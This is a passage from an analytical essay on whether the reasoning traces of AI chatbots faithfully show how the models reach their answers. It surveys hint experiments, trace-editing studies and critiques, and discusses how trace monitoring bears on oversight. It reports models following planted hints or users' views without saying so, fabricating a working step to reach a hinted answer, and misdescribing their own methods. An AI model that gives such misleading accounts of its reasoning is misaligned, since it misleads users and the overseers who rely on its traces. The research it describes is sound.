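OpenAI described the released text as abridged, while Quanta Magazine and Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* both quote the phrase "rewritten summary". The difference matters because an abridgement keeps the model's wording in the sentences that remain, but a rewrite may not. Alon and colleagues quote a line about how the huge degree of certain number systems might be "a source of possible counterexamples", and treat it as evidence of an insight by the model.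 If the editors reworded the text, that phrasing could be theirs or Codex's, though the idea may still have come from the model.

The mathematicians found very little in the text to explain why the model used a construction based on the number 3, when the version based on 2 is slightly simpler to write down. They call the reason unclear and mention a single line about "nuisances" that disappear with 3. The full trace might give the reason, or the model may never have written one down.

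The trace also matters for assigning credit. Melanie Matchett Wood noted that the AI's paper failed to cite closely related work. Mathematicians usually assume that a human who omits such work didn't know about it, but they can't assume that of a model trained on the literature. Judging from the chain of thought, Victor Wang thought the model had probably used papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. Readers can't tell from a correct proof whether it did, and an edited trace can give them only hints.

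OpenAI's own page did label the text as abridged, but Bubeck's statement to Quanta Magazine did not mention this. Two experts working on one document probably made a better summary than ChatGPT's automatic one. Smithsonian magazine quotes Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing at Leiden University, as saying that OpenAI also withheld the human-written prompts, the training data and the amount of computing used, and that this information is needed to judge what the result means scientifically.

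### Whether hiding counts against the marketing view

The secrecy is compatible with the claim that reasoning displays are only marketing, because competition gives companies reasons both to show reasoning and to hide it. OpenAI staff have described the appeal of showing it. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, recalled in a post reproduced by Mezha.Media's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3-mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025) that when the company briefed people before o1's release, seeing the chain of thought live was usually the "aha" moment. The representative who explained the o3-mini summaries to Jackson said they would give users "more clarity and confidence" in the answers. But publishing the full chain of thought would help rivals train their models. A summary keeps much of the appeal while giving rivals little they can use for training, so a company that cared only about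 sales would probably choose something close to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have chosen.

Rivals can distil a model by training their own to copy sequences of tokens that tend to end in right answers. This can succeed even if those sequences would mislead a reader about why the original model answered as it did, so a trace's value to rivals does not show that it informs users.

The companies' other reasons are legitimate, but most of them don't justify withholding as much of the trace as the companies do. A model may write out dangerous details in its trace and leave them out of its answer, which is a good reason to filter the trace. But with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic filtered only the dangerous parts and showed the rest. Raw traces are long and confusing, which is a good reason to show ordinary users a summary, but not to refuse the original to a developer who asks for it.

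OpenAI worries that gpt-oss traces could reveal a developer's instructions. Hiding the trace for this reason protects the developer, sometimes at the user's expense, as with the line about the clinic in the flu jab example. This concern is no reason to hide the trace from the developer who wrote the instructions.

Only two of the stated reasons would justify withholding the whole trace from paying developers. One is distillation. The other is that publishing traces would push companies to clean them up, which would spoil them for monitoring. The evidence points more towards distillation. Weil named it as the obstacle in 2025 while promising to show users more. In the same year, Anthropic was willing to discuss full access with individual customers through its sales team, which makes sense if the worry is about who receives the text. OpenAI lets developers read the raw traces of gpt-oss, whose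 weights any rival can already download. None of this proves that OpenAI's concern about monitoring was insincere, since a company can hold both reasons.

DeepSeek's openness needs the same scrutiny. It had published R1's weights, so anyone with suitable hardware could already read the traces, and hiding them in its own app would have protected very little. Showing them also attracted attention and users. The decision helped people who wanted to read the traces, but it doesn't show how useful either company thinks they are to readers any more than OpenAI's secrecy does.

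## Whether a trace mentions what swayed the answer

A company that showed users every word of the trace would meet the first premise, but the second, that the trace mentions whatever swayed the answer, could still be false. Nobody can test the second premise just by reading traces, because readers can't see what was left out. Researchers therefore introduce a known influence and count how often the trace mentions it.

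### How the hint experiment works

A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, and the model picks option B, which is right. The researcher then asks again in a new conversation, with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C" or a line of fake file data that marks C as correct. If the model sticks with B, the case drops out, because the hint had no visible effect. If it switches to C, the researcher checks whether the trace mentions the hint, usually by having another model read it. The score is a fraction:

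score = switched answers whose trace mentions the hint ÷ all answers that switched to the hinted option

Suppose that in a run of 100 questions, 30 answers switch to the hinted option, and the traces for 12 of those mention the hint. The score is 12/30, or 40%.

Some of those 30 may have switched by chance, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. To estimate how many, the researcher asks the 100 questions once more without a hint and finds that 5 answers land on the option the hint would have named. About 5 of the 30 switches would therefore have happened anyway, so there was no influence for their traces to mention. If the 12 mentions all belong to the other 25, the corrected score is 12/25, or 48%. The correction matters more when the hint is weak. If only 8 answers switch and 2 traces mention the hint, the raw score is 25%, but the corrected score is 2/3, or 67%.

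Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, instead subtract the switches expected by chance from those where the trace doesn't mention the hint. In the first example, subtracting 5 from the 18 unmentioned switches leaves about 13 in every 100 answers that were due to the hint. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to write more faithful traces, reduces the problem by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

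### The first scores

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They biased models by arranging the answers in a pattern or attributing an answer to an authority, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). The biases changed answers on a range of reasoning tasks without being mentioned in the chains of thought. A forum post titled *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the study as a test of whether the question produces the chain and the chain alone produces the answer, which the results did not support.

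In April 2025, Anthropic published the same kind of test on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two months earlier, it had offered Claude's visible thinking as a reason to trust the answers. On average, Claude's trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1's 39% of the time. For a group of more troubling hints, including one that said the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

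Anthropic also tried to raise the score by training Claude on harder maths and coding problems, which should have made it rely more on its written reasoning. The score improved at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test scenarios their traces mentioned using the hints less than 2% of the time. The models often argued for the wrong answer in their traces. In Anthropic's illustration, a model gets a hint that fish increases the risk of cancer and writes a long argument that fish is the correct answer.

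### Why later scores differ

Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions, each with six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the trace mentioned the hint in 7,161 of those cases (69.7%). The rate for R1 was 74.8%, nearly double what Anthropic found for the same model. Young's hints were more explicit and Young's judge counted more things as a mention, which may explain the gap. The hosted version of R1 may also have changed between the two studies.

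The choice of judge alone can greatly change the score. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether each trace depended on the hint. A second method searched for telltale words and sent only the unclear traces to a panel of three models, and it scored the same cases at 82.6%. On the professor hints, the main judge gave 53.9% and the second method gave 97.3%. A trace that mentions the professor's view but argues for the same option on other grounds would pass the word search but might fail the judge.

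Young's results also varied by type of hint. Traces were most likely to mention an answer key that someone had obtained without permission (79.4%) and least likely to mention a claim that the model had chosen a particular option in an earlier conversation (35.5%). Pressure to stay consistent or to agree with someone is much more common in everyday chats than a stolen answer key.

One of Young's findings favours showing the trace. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of traces contained signs of the hint, compared with only 28.6% of final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. Someone who reads the trace can learn about influences that the answer leaves out.

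Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, ran 9,154 trials on 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, but did not systematically record how the questions were sampled. Any hint in a question pointed to a wrong option. When the prompt only asked the models to think step by step, they mentioned the hint in 394 of 1,908 trials, or 20.7%. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised this to 21.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling them to check for hints and report them raised it to 100%. But when Mehta gave the same instruction with questions that contained no hint, 150 of 220 responses, or 68.2%, still counted as reporting one. In a separate experiment, the instruction cut accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7%, and the models followed the misleading hints more often.

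The 20.7% is not comparable with Anthropic's 25%, because it includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and so had no influence to report. When models were not told to report hints, they chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint in 382 of 3,819 trials, or 10%. Some of these may have been ordinary mistakes, since models chose each of the other two wrong options about 9% of the time on average across the main experiment.

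The 68.2% figure is also doubtful, because Mehta detected mentions by searching for words such as "hint", "tag" and "notice" and did not have people check the results. A response that correctly reported finding no hints would therefore count as mentioning one. The finding that monitoring made no difference is more reliable, because Mehta counted mentions the same way in both groups.

Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, and 99.4% of the responses in the ordinary condition were yes. Mehta takes this as evidence that the omissions were deliberate, but concedes that the question may have prompted that answer.

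In October 2026, Dhoot and colleagues tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model got 60 graduate-level science questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four tries. A fake answer tag swayed all eleven. Corrected for chance, the share of questions on which a model followed the tag without mentioning it ranged from 3% for gpt-oss-120b to 38% for GPT-5.5. Outsiders can test only the text that OpenAI releases for GPT-5.5, not its raw trace, so part of that 38% may come from a summariser leaving out mentions of the tag.

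### Influences closer to everyday use

Most people reveal their views to chatbots, though they don't paste in answer keys. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions on which a user's outlook might matter, along with clues to that outlook, such as political leaning or level of expertise. In one scenario, a county board was voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees. Some clues appeared in the user's message, and others came from a tool, as they would if a chatbot searched someone's emails or notes. Some clues stated the user's preference outright, and others only implied it.

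Gema and colleagues counted only cases in which the model had taken no firm side without the clue. They also checked whether the trace recorded a decision to suit the user. Mentioning the clue was not enough, because a trace can note that the user is conservative and then argue the conservative side as if on its merits.

The answers matched the user's preference in 43% to 58% of cases, depending on how the clue arrived. In all 15 models, the trace recorded the decision less often when the clue came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between user and tool was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for one version of OLMo. Telling the models to name their sources reduced silent tailoring to clues from tools, relative to clues in the user's message, in seven models but increased it in four. Telling them about monitoring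 had little effect, as in Mehta's study. So these traces were least informative when a chatbot used personal material that the user might not know it had read.

Omissions also occur when researchers haven't planted anything to sway the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts, though in a fairly low percentage of responses.

### Hints that the model has to work out

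A hint that names the answer takes no reasoning to follow, so a model can use it without writing anything down. Anthropic acknowledged this limit in its study and suggested that on harder tasks, a model might have to mention its real reasons. Emmons and colleagues tested the idea in 2025 on Google's Gemini models with hints that the model had to calculate. For example, a hint might give the number of the correct option as the remainder when 17 times 23 is divided by 4. The remainder is 3, so the hint points to C. A model that cannot calculate this in a single pass has to write out the working, where a reader can see it.

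Dhoot and colleagues repeated the test on their eleven models. For most of them, the rate of following these harder hints without mentioning them fell to about chance, and for GPT-5.5 it dropped from 38% to 5%. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the hints, but its reasoning almost always mentioned them. Similarly, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Progress Report* (2025) that when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the chain almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice.

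Dhoot and colleagues could not tell why silent following fell. The models may have failed to decode the harder hints, or they may have avoided using them once they had to write out their reasoning. Which hints require writing also depends on the model. Most models needed to write out multi-digit multiplications, but Claude Opus 4.8 could nearly always solve them without doing so.

This reply is more useful to someone monitoring a model for complicated plans than to someone asking a chatbot about a flu jab. The influences a chatbot user would most want to know about are often simple, such as an operator's instruction or the user's own stated opinion, and a model can follow them without doing any arithmetic.

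### An incomplete trace and a false one

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint experiment treats an omission as an error. A model's computation is spread over a huge number of operations, so any account of a few hundred words must omit most of them. The reasons the account does give may still have affected the answer.

To test this, the researchers generated many traces for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of several would mention the hint. If 20 of 100 traces mention it, the chance is 20% for a single trace and about 60% for four. For the professor hint, a small Gemma model reached almost 90% with 16 traces, while two Llama models stayed below 50%. For hints in fake file data or marked with black squares, extra traces barely helped. The researchers conclude that many omissions come from compression,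 since models could sometimes produce the missing mention. They argue that luck alone would have raised the scores for every kind of hint. But the same pattern would appear if models mentioned professors some of the time and file data almost never, and most users read only one trace anyway.

Zaman and Srivastava have a stronger point. When they took a trace written under the influence of a hint and added it to the same question without the hint, it often still pushed the model towards the hinted answer, even if the trace never mentioned the hint. The written argument had therefore helped to produce the answer. But the second premise still fails, because the hint had shaped the argument and a reader would see no sign of it. In the flu example, the clinic's instruction might lead the model to list every point in favour of January and none against. Each point could be true and could have affected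 the answer, but the reader would not learn why the trace contained only those points.

In successive versions of OLMo-3, an open model whose makers publish its intermediate training stages, Dhoot and colleagues found both traces that disclosed the influence of a planted hint and traces that hid it. The model followed hints most often, and most openly, after the stage in which it learned to imitate example replies. Its traces often worked out the right answer, noted that it conflicted with the hinted one and explained why the model gave way. After a later stage that trained it on pairs of better and worse replies, the model followed hints less often, but when it did, its traces tended to build an argument leading to the hinted answer and present that answer as the model's own idea. Such traces omit the hint and also give the reader a wrong account of where the answer came from. The result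 covers only one family of models.

### How well people report their own reasons

People also misreport why they did something, and psychologists ran hint experiments on them long before language models existed. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes one by Norman Maier, in which people had to find a way to reach two hanging cords at once. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When someone was stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and the person usually found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third reported the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had first seen a useless clue, and all of them credited that clue instead.

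Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it had influenced their choice.

In another study, Nisbett and Wilson had students memorise word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later name a detergent. The pairs raised the frequency of target answers such as "Tide" from 10% to 20%, but students explained their choices by saying, for instance, that their mother used it. The researchers divided the number of students who reported an influence by the number the pairs had swayed, which they estimated by subtracting those who would have given the answer anyway. This ratio, the corrected hint score, ranged from 0 to 244%, so for some words many more students reported an influence than had experienced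 one.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people work out a plausible cause rather than observe the real one, and are right mainly when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. Later work disputes how widely this applies. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people choose repeatedly between homes to rent or films to watch, then report how much each feature had mattered. The reports correlated with the weights that a statistical model inferred from the choices, on average at 0.80 and 0.86 for homes and 0.57 for films. Observers who saw all of a person's choices were less accurate, which suggests that people have some direct knowledge of how they choose. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study tested whether people knew what caused their decision, not whether they knew how they made it.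 *Stranger than Fiction* points out that some people may hear "why did you choose those?" as a request for a justification, and give one.

The comparison makes the omissions less surprising, but it doesn't support the companies' claim. We don't usually treat a shopper's explanation as a view of the shopper's thinking, whereas Anthropic told users that they could "observe the way Claude thinks". The human studies also mostly concern explanations people gave after choosing. A trace comes before the answer, so it is more like a person thinking aloud, and one might hope it would mention what swayed the answer more often.

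### What a user can infer

A factor absent from the trace may still have decided the answer. Researchers can forget this as easily as users can. Barez and colleagues found that 16 of 42 medical AI papers treated chain of thought as a way to make a model interpretable. A mention is more informative because it shows that the factor was available to the model, but it does not show that the factor affected the answer. In 1,331 trials of Mehta's main experiment, the response mentioned the misleading hint and still gave the right answer.

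Users can sometimes run a version of the experiment themselves. Someone who told the chatbot they hoped to get the flu jab in January could ask again in a new conversation without that remark, preferably several times each way to allow for chance. If the answers differ consistently, the remark mattered, whether or not the trace mentions it. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may still use the remark, so the user would have to turn that memory off first. The method works only for influences the user knows about and can remove, so it cannot test the clinic's instruction, which is present in every conversation.

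## Whether the written steps produce the answer

The third premise, that the written steps produced the answer, can be false even when the trace leaves nothing out, so researchers test it separately.

### Editing a trace

In the basic experiment, a researcher deletes or alters part of a finished trace and has the model answer from the edited text. If the answer changes, the model was using that part.

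Experiments can also add text to a trace. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted a hint into the thinking section of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models, let each model continue from there, and counted how often the answer still contained the expected content. Across 45,000 responses to 50 questions, the traces shaped the answers, so a trace is more than a commentary running alongside the computation.

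That doesn't settle how much of an ordinary trace matters. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tests this by stopping a trace after each sentence and making the model answer at once. Suppose a model writes 40 sentences and answers B, but already gives B confidently when stopped after the twelfth. The remaining 28 sentences did not lead it to B, although one of them could have revealed a mistake.

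Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, scored individual steps in the traces of eleven open-weight models. To score a step, they changed its numbers slightly, added the words "The final result is", and measured the probability of the model's original answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too, because a step that is redundant when the others are right may matter when one of them is wrong. The percentages in this invented example are the probability of the original answer.

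| Earlier steps | This step as written | This step altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| Altered | 40% | 10% | 30 points |

The score is the average of the two differences, which here is (0.05 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.175. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less.

On a standard set of competition maths problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. When the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps, it kept most of its accuracy. When they deleted the highest-scoring steps instead, its accuracy fell quickly. High-scoring and low-scoring steps were mixed together throughout the traces, so a reader could not skip to the ones that affected the answer.

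Some of the decorative steps were self-checks. In one example, the model had written a correct check, but it gave a wrong answer after the researchers altered the numbers that came before the check. In a case like this, the check has no effect on the answer, though a reader who saw it would naturally find the answer more reliable.

The percentages could be off in either direction. The cut-off counts a step as real even if its effect is tiny. But the model has to answer immediately after the step, so the score misses steps that matter only because of what the model would have written next. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures how much each step changes the likelihood that the model ends up at a particular answer, which is better suited to detecting such steps. In wrong answers by reasoning models, several kinds of step affected the outcome, but the step that stated the final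 answer affected it most.

Tests that delete or alter steps can also be misleading. Barez and colleagues describe a model that still answers 12 after a researcher deletes "144 = 12 × 12" from its working for the square root of 144, which they take as a sign that it was not relying on that step. But they also point out that models often have several routes to the same answer, and that another can take over when one is blocked, so the deleted step may still have contributed to the original answer. An edited trace may also be unlike anything the model would write, and the model's response to it may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

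### Dots instead of words

If much of a trace makes no difference to the answer, meaningless text might sometimes work just as well. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, using a tiny model of 34 million parameters and an artificial puzzle. In a simplified version, the model gets a list such as 05, 75, 22 and 13 and has to say whether any three entries add up to zero when it adds each column separately and keeps only the last digit. Here the answer is yes, because the columns of 75, 22 and 13 both add up to 10 (7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3).

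A written chain of thought for this puzzle lists the sum of every pair, so the model only has to find a third entry that completes one of the pairs. The researchers trained the model on a mix of these chains and sequences that had dots instead. On lists of 12 entries, models that answered immediately scored 66%, which is close to guessing, while models that had dots before the answer scored 100%.

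Dots can help because a model computes at every token position, so each extra dot gives it another place to work out, say, the sum of one pair. But these computations happen in parallel, so dots cannot replace written steps on problems where each step depends on the previous one. The models also needed special training. Those trained only on dots scored about 71%, no better than models that answered immediately, and commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5, gained nothing from dots.

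Some larger models now gain from dots without that training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, added dots, counting sequences or the alphabet to questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to 72% on this type of question and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. With its normal thinking switched off, Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, improved from 31% to 46% on the equations. But Qwen 3 480B gained a little on one task and nothing on addition.

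These models can therefore do several steps of work that nobody could find in their text, but they don't necessarily do so whenever they write words. Brauer and colleagues compared DeepSeek V3's internal values when it solved the equations with dots and with written steps. With dots, the intermediate results were spread across the dots. With written steps, each result appeared inside the model just before the model wrote it down, so in that experiment the written working did follow the computation.

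### Traces from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues at Arizona State University asked whether a trace has to make sense to help. They used mazes because a program can check every line of a trace about a maze. A*, a standard search method, finds a route and records each square it considers. The researchers trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with its A* record and the correct route.

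The model trained with search records found a correct route in 79.9% of new mazes of the same type, compared with 10% for a model trained only on mazes and routes. The researchers then trained a third model on shuffled records, so that each maze came with the record for a different one. This model found a correct route in 83.3% of the new mazes, although none of the records it wrote was a valid search of the maze it was solving.

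Even the model trained on correct records sometimes reached a correct route through an invalid trace. On mazes like those in its training, this happened in 2.3% of correct routes. In a separate experiment with harder mazes than the model had trained on, it happened in nearly half of them.

Further reinforcement learning that rewarded results made models better at finding routes but did not reliably improve their traces. Models trained on cave-like mazes with correct records went from solving 56.2% of mazes to 89.1%, but the share of their correct routes that had a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. This fits Izmailov's doubt that reinforcement learning pushes models towards faithful chains of thought.

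When only some of the training records came from the wrong maze, accuracy dipped, then recovered as their share approached 100%. The researchers concluded that consistency matters more than correctness. A regular pattern of text before the answer may help the model reach it, even if the pattern makes no sense as a search.

The researchers in this experiment changed the training data and did not edit traces while a model was answering. The experiment shows that a trace can help without being a true account of the solution, but it does not show that the trace played no part in producing the answer. The third model might depend heavily on its nonsensical trace, in a way unrelated to what the lines appear to mean.

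### Working built backwards

The maze models produced nonsense that a program could identify. Barez and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's 2025 research that would be harder for a reader to spot. A prompt asked for the result of a calculation involving a cosine and hinted that the answer was 4. The model wrote out several steps, including one that gave the cosine as 0.8, and arrived at 4.

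The steps include 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. The model seems to have worked backward from the hinted answer to the cosine it needed, then presented that number as a step toward the answer. Examining the model's internals showed that the hint determined the result and the written steps had little effect on it. Someone checking the multiplication would find that 5 × 0.8 is 4, but would need a calculator to discover that the cosine was made up.

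Hint experiments usually show only that a trace left something out. In this case, the researchers also found that the model had worked in the reverse order of its written steps.

Barez and colleagues attribute such mismatches partly to how language models compute. A model runs many processes in parallel within each pass, but text presents steps one at a time. When asked for 24 ÷ 3, a model may simultaneously recall the answer, recognise 24 from the eight times table and do the division. A trace that describes long division covers at most one of these processes. The researchers add that much of the evidence on internal computation comes from small models and may not carry over perfectly to larger ones.

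"Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability" warns that people already rely on reasoning traces as if they matched the computation behind the answer. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret models, as did 17 of 27 papers on autonomous vehicles. In a hypothetical example, a car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a fixed sign, while the chain of thought reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believe the text would then look for the fault in the wrong place.

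### The case against calling it thinking

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) go further and ask researchers to stop treating this text as thinking at all. Their argument has several parts, and some could be right even if others are wrong.

According to the paper, a trace's resemblance to human thought is not evidence of such thought. Traces contain expressions such as "hmm" and "aha" because models learn from text that people wrote. When a person says "aha", something in their understanding has just changed. A model, according to the paper, has no such internal state, and its next pass differs from the last only because the input is one token longer. The general point is sound, but the argument about "aha" is weaker than it seems. On the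 next pass, the model computes the same internal values for the earlier text again, so whatever made "aha" likely is still available to it. Whether that was anything like a realisation depends on those internal values, and can't be determined from the word itself or the fact that it adds only one token.

The paper then argues that good traces and good answers are only loosely connected. Its main evidence is the maze experiments and a study in which the group trained Llama and Qwen models to answer questions in ordinary language. Models trained on incorrect traces with correct answers did better than models trained on correct traces. The paper adds that people cannot easily check the traces of a model like R1, which run to pages even on simple problems, so they tend to read parts of them, recognise familiar phrases and assume the rest is sound.

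Kambhampati and colleagues also reject the idea that a longer trace means the model is trying harder. A model's traces got longer as mazes got harder when the mazes were like those in its training, but this relationship disappeared on a different kind of maze. When the group gave a model 100 grids with no walls between start and finish, it solved 5, and in many cases it kept writing until it reached its length limit. This is strong evidence against using length to measure effort, though it comes from a small model tested on problems unlike any in its training.

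Finally, the paper argues that treating the text as thinking makes users too confident in wrong answers and leads developers to make traces readable even when that makes answers less accurate. DeepSeek's R1-Zero model produced traces that mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek then used curated English examples to make the traces more readable, and according to the paper, the retrained model gave fewer correct answers. Kambhampati and colleagues would rather let models use whatever intermediate text works best and have users or outside programs check the answers.

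Kambhampati and colleagues suggest instead that the written steps work like an addition to the prompt that makes a good answer more likely, an idea they call speculative. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Kambhampati compared this to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory.

The experiments support the claim that traces need not have a human-readable meaning. They give much less support to the idea that the readable content of a leading model's trace is a coincidence. The paper also excludes requests to search the web or run a program, because outside software has to parse them. Chatbots now often mix such requests with reasoning, so the paper's argument doesn't cover everything users see.

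### Text as stored working

Text can affect a model's answer without describing how the model reached it. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which you solve a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, your memory returns to what it was when you entered the room. In each interval, you can read the board and add one word.

When solving a problem on a board, you would probably write down intermediate results, but not every calculation behind them. You might also use abbreviations or symbols that make sense only to you. You would need the board to solve the problem, but someone watching could still misunderstand what you wrote. Levy and colleagues propose that a model uses its trace in the same way. They call the trace "state", meaning stored information that a process needs to continue.

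The Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, illustrate the difference between state and explanation. Each number follows from all the ones before it, so a program needs the first five to compute 42. But the list doesn't show how the program computed it. A program could work out two numbers at a time and write down only the second. It could also add 10 to every number it stores and subtract 10 before using it. The list would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which would work just as well for the program but mislead a reader.

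Whether language models use private codes like this is a separate question. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that training on human language may push models to use words in roughly their ordinary sense. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) gives this some support in arithmetic. Removing everything from the chains except numbers and symbols had little effect on performance. The models seem to have used the numbers in a form that a person could follow, while the surrounding sentences were mostly unnecessary. But models do not always use the numbers they write. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations.

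Results with dots complicate the comparison of a trace to a whiteboard. A row of dots stores no results, yet it roughly doubled DeepSeek V3's score on the equations. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that each extra token adds a little computing capacity, but the gain over a whole row of dots can be large. A long trace may therefore help a model both by storing results and by giving it more room to compute, and a reader can see only the stored results.

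The paper also describes a conflict between using the text as a model's working notes and using it as an explanation for people. The best working notes might be compressed or unreadable, but a good explanation has to be clear to a person. Training a model to write clearer traces could therefore make them less useful as working notes, as may have happened with R1.

### Small models, new models and hard problems

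Much of this evidence comes from small or old models, a fair objection that researchers have partly tested. The maze models had about 380 million parameters, and the New York University model was smaller still. Zhao and colleagues studied models with up to 1.1 trillion parameters. The larger ones generally wrote fewer decorative steps, but even in the best result, nearly 30% of steps were decorative. The maze researchers also got largely consistent results when they retrained Qwen3 8B, an existing language model. Dots did nothing for commercial models in 2023 but now help several much larger models, so in that respect size has made the problem worse.

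Almost all the evidence still comes from open-weight models. Altering individual steps requires the raw trace and a way to make the model continue from an edited copy, so outsiders cannot repeat Zhao and colleagues' experiment on hosted models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

Apple researchers reported in 2025 that reasoning models suffered a "complete accuracy collapse" under surprisingly simple conditions. Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the results were "wrong" and blamed a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards "do not suffer from this issue", but he presented no test of this and said that it would be interesting to revisit the results. His claim is plausible, given how many hard problems newer models have solved.

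But the third premise is about how models solve problems, and the Apple result is only about whether they can solve certain ones. A model might solve all of Apple's puzzles even if 30% of its written steps did nothing to produce the answer. Bubeck's reply therefore addresses doubts about whether models can reason, but not doubts about whether the text shows that reasoning. In October 2026 tests by Dhoot and colleagues, GPT-5.5 also followed a simple planted answer without mentioning it more often than any other model tested.

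A stronger reply is that a model cannot do all the computation for a hard problem in a single pass, so it must do part of it through the written steps. Barez and colleagues list this as an opposing view. They accept that a chain of thought may be partly faithful on complex tasks, and that researchers should judge this task by task.

Several experiments support this. Theory and the New York University study both indicate that dots cannot replace text on strictly sequential problems. In the hint experiments, models rarely followed a hint without mentioning it when they had to calculate what it meant. Removing the highest-scoring steps from a trace quickly ruined the answers. But these results show only that some of the text is necessary, not which parts, and most questions that people ask chatbots are not this hard. A question like "Is there any point in getting it in January?" may need no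 written steps, so its trace could be entirely decorative.

### What insight into a model's internals would take

The experiments suggest that a reader can learn from a trace how the model reached its answer only if the written steps affected the answer and mean roughly the same thing to the model as to the reader. Establishing either condition requires changing the text, the values inside the model, or both.

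Brauer and colleagues converted the values inside DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 at each dot into the words those values most favoured, then had a language model pick out the likely intermediate results from the top 50. It recovered the hidden results 82% to 94% of the time without being told what they were. To check that the model being studied was using these results, the researchers took two questions that added the same number to different facts and copied the internal values at the dots from one question to the other. On average, the answer to the question they came from rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

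Zhao and colleagues also intervened inside the model. They found a pattern of internal values that distinguished influential steps from decorative ones, and added this pattern while the model processed self-checks that had not been affecting its answer. At best, this corrected about half of the wrong answers.

A model's account of its reasoning can also contradict its internal computation. According to Barez and colleagues' summary of Anthropic's research, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly by estimating the sum of a number near 36 and one near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it describes the method taught in schools, adding the last digits and carrying the one.

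These methods have limits. Brauer and colleagues could check their findings because they used short questions with a known intermediate result, but nobody knows in advance what the intermediate results should be for advice about a flu jab. Barez and colleagues warn that swapping internal values can change the meaning of the text in unintended ways. They also suggest training a second model to recognise traces that really led to the answer, but note that it would struggle with unfamiliar kinds of reasoning.

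A company that wanted to offer real insight could start with the simplest of these tests, measuring how often its summaries describe steps that influenced the answer and publishing the figure for each type of question. Testing every answer live would take a lot of computation, because the score used by Zhao and colleagues needs four measurements per step, or 2,000 for a 500-step trace. A sample would be enough for a published average, but users could not tell from an average whether the steps on their screen had produced the answer below them.

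## What readers learn from a trace

The fourth premise is that a trace is useful only to a reader who can understand it, even if the trace is complete and every step helped to produce the answer. "Understanding" can mean several things, and researchers test them in different ways.

| What a reader may gain | In the flu jab example | How researchers measure it |
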